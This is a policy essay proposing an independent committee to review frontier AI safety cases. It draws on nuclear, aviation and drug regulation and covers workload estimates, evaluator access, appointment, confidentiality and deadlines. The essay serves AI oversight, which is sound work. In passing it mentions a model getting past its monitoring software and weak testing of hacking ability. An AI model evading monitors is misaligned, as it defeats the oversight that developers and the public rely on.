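Review after release comes too late to stop a bad decision, but it can use evidence of how people and companies use the model. Barrett and colleagues want each safety case to state how long it remains valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's approval to lapse or weaken automatically when something material changes. The committee could then reopen a case when one of these events occurred, without following every update.

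### Five models in sixteen weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 between 9 June and 28 September 2026, about one model every four weeks. It released two more, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

NuScale's application took about 43 months to reach the reactor committee's final letter. At Anthropic's pace, a developer would release about 47 models in that time. The company and the NRC's staff did most of the work in those 43 months, so the comparison is a little unfair to the reactor committee. But members of an AI committee would soon run out of time to review so many models.

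Suppose a committee has 12 members who each work 100 days a year, about what the NRC asks of its reactor committee, for a total of 1,200 days. Five developers release 40 models a year, including Anthropic's 13. If a full review takes 80 days, the same as one round of work on the DeepMind safety case, the committee could review 15 of those models. The 80-day estimate is reasonable, since Anthropic has written that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

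The alternative is to review each developer's evaluation plan and argument template once a year. An argument template is the reasoning a developer reuses from one model to the next, with gaps for the new results. Suppose the annual review takes 120 days per developer. The committee also reviews one release in five, and each of these reviews takes 40 days because members need to check only the results and any departures from the template.

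| Approach | Reviews a year | Days needed | Share of the committee's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release in full | 40 | 3,200 | 267% |
| Plans and templates only | 5 | 600 | 50% |
| Plans and templates, plus one release in five | 13 | 920 | 77% |

Reviewing every release would take 32 members. A committee of 12 has 1,200 days, and reviewing Anthropic's models alone would use 1,040 of them. The combined approach would leave 280 days for looking into dissents and weakened plans, enough for 28 cases at ten days each.

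The result depends heavily on a full review taking 80 days of members' time. If it took 30, they could just manage all 40 releases. Speed would still be a problem, because a panel of six working two days a week would need almost seven weeks for an 80-day review, and Anthropic would usually have released another model by then.

Templates also carry a risk, since an error in one affects every model that relies on it. A developer may also treat a model as routine when it has a new ability that the template doesn't cover, as the FAA did with MCAS. Developers should therefore have to report departures from the template, and the committee should be able to withdraw its approval after an incident.

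### Finding out what happened in March

Final reports rarely show how a team's position changed or whether new evidence justified the change, so the committee would need other records.

Some companies already give outside evaluators considerable access. OpenAI has agreed to give four organizations access, as needed, to unfinished versions of its models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Access to people and their messages is narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators can read the company's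 internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

A second-tier body could manage with less access to the company because it mainly needs the review team's files. A government can order its own institute to keep those files and show them to the committee. A private evaluator's contract would have to allow this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have the developer's meeting notes and decision logs, and to draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason. The committee could apply the same rule to a review team that says it has lost its correspondence.

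The March agreement was made on a video call, so there may be no correspondence to read. To deal with this, the team would have to write down who asked for a change to a plan, why, and what new evidence supported it before the change could take effect. In the example, the team would give the late network copy as the reason and would have no new evidence to list.

Such a rule might make people less candid, which was also the AEC's objection to publishing safety reports. But the note would record decisions, not every remark, and the committee could read it in confidence. A team could also invent a technical reason for a concession, so members would sometimes have to question the people who were on the call.

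The committee may also want to repeat some tests. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit giving moderate assurance would take several months and cost $1 million or more. Repeating such an audit for each of the eight sampled releases would therefore cost at least $8 million, most of what the US government's AI testing centre gets in a year. Repeating one or two and relying on documents for the rest would make more sense.

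### Judging a test without an agreed standard

Members of the reactor committee can compare a staff decision with a written rule, but AI reviewers have few such rules. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* noted that the field had no well-established method for making safety arguments. Testers still struggle to interpret their results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make sure that a result is informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, calls tests of several interacting AI agents "a mess".

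The committee could therefore rarely prove that the written questions fell below an accepted standard. But it could point out that the team had wanted the two-week test in January and had since learned nothing that made it less necessary. That argument works even where experts disagree about methods.

A shared blind spot leaves no earlier and stricter position to find, so the committee needs people whose job is to attack the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends such "dialectical opponents" because anyone who builds a safety case is trying to reach a particular conclusion. A developer might, for example, test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. One or two committee members could take the opponent's role in each review and write their objections before they read the team's report.

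### Appointment and pay

The NRC's commissioners choose the committee that reviews their own staff, and the FDA's peptide panel shows what can happen when a minister has strong views about the outcome. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the board members of an AI audit overseer, and giving many of the seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments would find it harder than one to pack the board, but might take years to agree on how to set it up.

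A national committee could start sooner. Scientific academies or other outside bodies could nominate its members, and the legislature could confirm them. If members served a single long term, they would not need to please anyone to be reappointed. The weakness is that the legislature may also want a particular answer from the committee.

Developers could pay for the committee as long as they didn't choose its members or set its budget. AI companies would fund Hassabis's proposed standards body, and most of its board members would be independent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or paying them from a central fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

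A levy of just over $1 million a year on each of five developers would pay for an AI committee if it cost as much as the reactor committee did in 2023, although AI experts may expect higher fees. The law should fix the levy for several years at a time, so that companies could not use each year's budget to punish the committee for an unwelcome letter.

Finding 12 independent members may be harder than paying them. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Many who leave these companies still own shares, which are hard to sell if the company is private.

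But 12 is a small number, and the members don't all have to be machine-learning researchers. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had experience in safety engineering and governance as well as machine learning and AI evaluation, and some had never worked on a safety case before. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit but let other specialists contribute if they disclose their shares. A committee could similarly hear shareholders as expert witnesses without giving them a vote.

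### Secrets and deadlines

Some findings have to stay confidential, because a detailed account of how a model got past its monitoring software could help someone else do the same. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

The US government has disclosed much less about its own reviews. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts this with export controls on encryption, for which the government published clear technical thresholds while keeping its assessment methods classified.

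A committee could follow the same principle. In the example, it could tell the public that the review team had dropped one of eleven tests, that the committee had objected, and how the agency had answered. None of this would reveal how the test worked. The committee should write the summary itself, because the agency might be tempted to remove embarrassing facts. The agency could ask the committee to leave out particular facts, and an arbitrator could settle any dispute.

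The agency also needs a deadline for its reply. The NRC has had 90 days to answer the reactor committee's proposed rules, which would be too long for AI review because Anthropic would typically release three models in that time. Ten working days seems more suitable for a question about a test the team has dropped.

Suppose the committee writes to the head of the review team's agency on 14 April, asking the agency either to restore the two-week test or to present the evidence that made it unnecessary. The reply is due on 28 April, while the model is still in training. The agency might restore a shorter version of the test, using the parts of the network copy that are ready.

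The agency might also answer that a closely related model failed completely at a similar task in February, and that the team forgot to mention this in its note. The committee could then accept the change as a reasonable but poorly documented judgement. If the agency didn't answer by the deadline, the committee would publish its summary the next day, but it could not force the agency to run the test.

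### No licence to withhold

Even an agency that agreed with the committee might be unable to stop the developer. The NRC can refuse a reactor licence and the FDA can keep a drug off the market, but in most countries a developer needs no licence to train or release a model. OpenAI has proposed international safety standards but has said they would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

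It is unclear how voluntary AI review is in the United States. De Mooy reports that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days this summer. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, published that June, described the result as in practice a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. When officials use power this way, a second-tier body could also protect developers by asking the government to explain its evidence for blocking a model.

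Where officials have no such power, the committee's letter can still change what the review team says about the model. A board of directors, an insurer or a large customer might act on the warning. The reactor committee has much more influence because it advises people who can refuse a licence.

A developer that dislikes the letters could also stop sharing its models. A government could discourage this by refusing to buy models that had not gone through both tiers of review. That would have little effect on a company that doesn't sell to governments, so a voluntary system could always lose access to the developer it most needed to examine.

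### What others have proposed

Most published proposals would strengthen the first tier. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that governments seriously consider approval regulation, under which a developer would need permission before taking certain steps with a model, much as a drug company needs the FDA's. The report draws partly on "An FDA for AI", an earlier proposal by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell. It recommends several preparatory steps for governments to take before applying approval rules to frontier models.

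In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, sets out five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on using AI to build better AI. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would do the testing, according to InfoCom. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block models it judged unsafe.

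OpenAI's leaders published their own ideas within hours. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set level of capability. OpenAI would base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code, and its chief scientist concedes that such figures are hard to compare between companies. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

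These plans would make a second tier more useful, because a review team that can block a model worth billions will face more pressure to compromise than one that can only publish a report. A committee would also have a definite decision to advise on.

Proposals to oversee auditors come closer to a second tier. *Outsider Oversight* supports an oversight board that could discipline auditors, require companies to change auditors periodically and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues go further. At the third of their four levels of assurance, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. They think this level might be feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon, but they are unsure.

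An overseer that inspects finished audits would probably find the dropped test a year later, when it went through the team's files. It could then discipline the team or take away its accreditation, and that threat might make other teams more careful. But by then the developer would have released the model and perhaps a dozen successors. To help with that model, the overseer would need the power to read the team's files during training.

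### Alternatives to a standing committee

A government could start by better protecting people who disagree. Members of a review team would get a confidential route to someone outside their management, and developers would promise not to punish employees who spoke to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, while OpenAI disputed this and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, such a promise may be necessary because other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

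The committee could also sit inside the developer. British nuclear site licences require the operator to have a nuclear safety committee that includes at least one person from outside its operations. If the operator intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell the regulator and give its reasons.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement without the legal duty. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or use. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A law modelled on the British licences could require the company to refer these decisions to the advisory group, add outside members to it and report any advice the company rejected.

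An internal committee would see technical details and arguments that never leave the company. It might object to the March agreement if its members cared more about the missing test than about the six weeks. But the agreement gave the developer what it wanted, and the members would depend on the developer for their seats. An internal committee would therefore be useful in addition to outside review, but a poor substitute for it.

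Two separate review teams would be a stronger alternative. Simulator trials by several countries' regulators led to the stricter pilot training for the 737 MAX. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call on AI companies to admit several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly have different assignments, so they add expertise but may not check one another's answers.

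If a second team had written its own plan in January and never joined the March call, it might have insisted on the two-week test. Nobody would have had to reconstruct the negotiation afterwards. But if the developer could choose which team to hire next time, the teams might compete to be accommodating, so the government or an independent fund would have to assign them.

Assigning a second full testing team to a few randomly chosen models would be more practical than assigning one to every model. Having two teams test every model would roughly double the cost of testing and use up scarce experts, and both teams could still make the same mistake if they relied on the same software. The developer would not know in advance which models had been chosen, and a committee could compare the two teams' plans before either team had seen a result.
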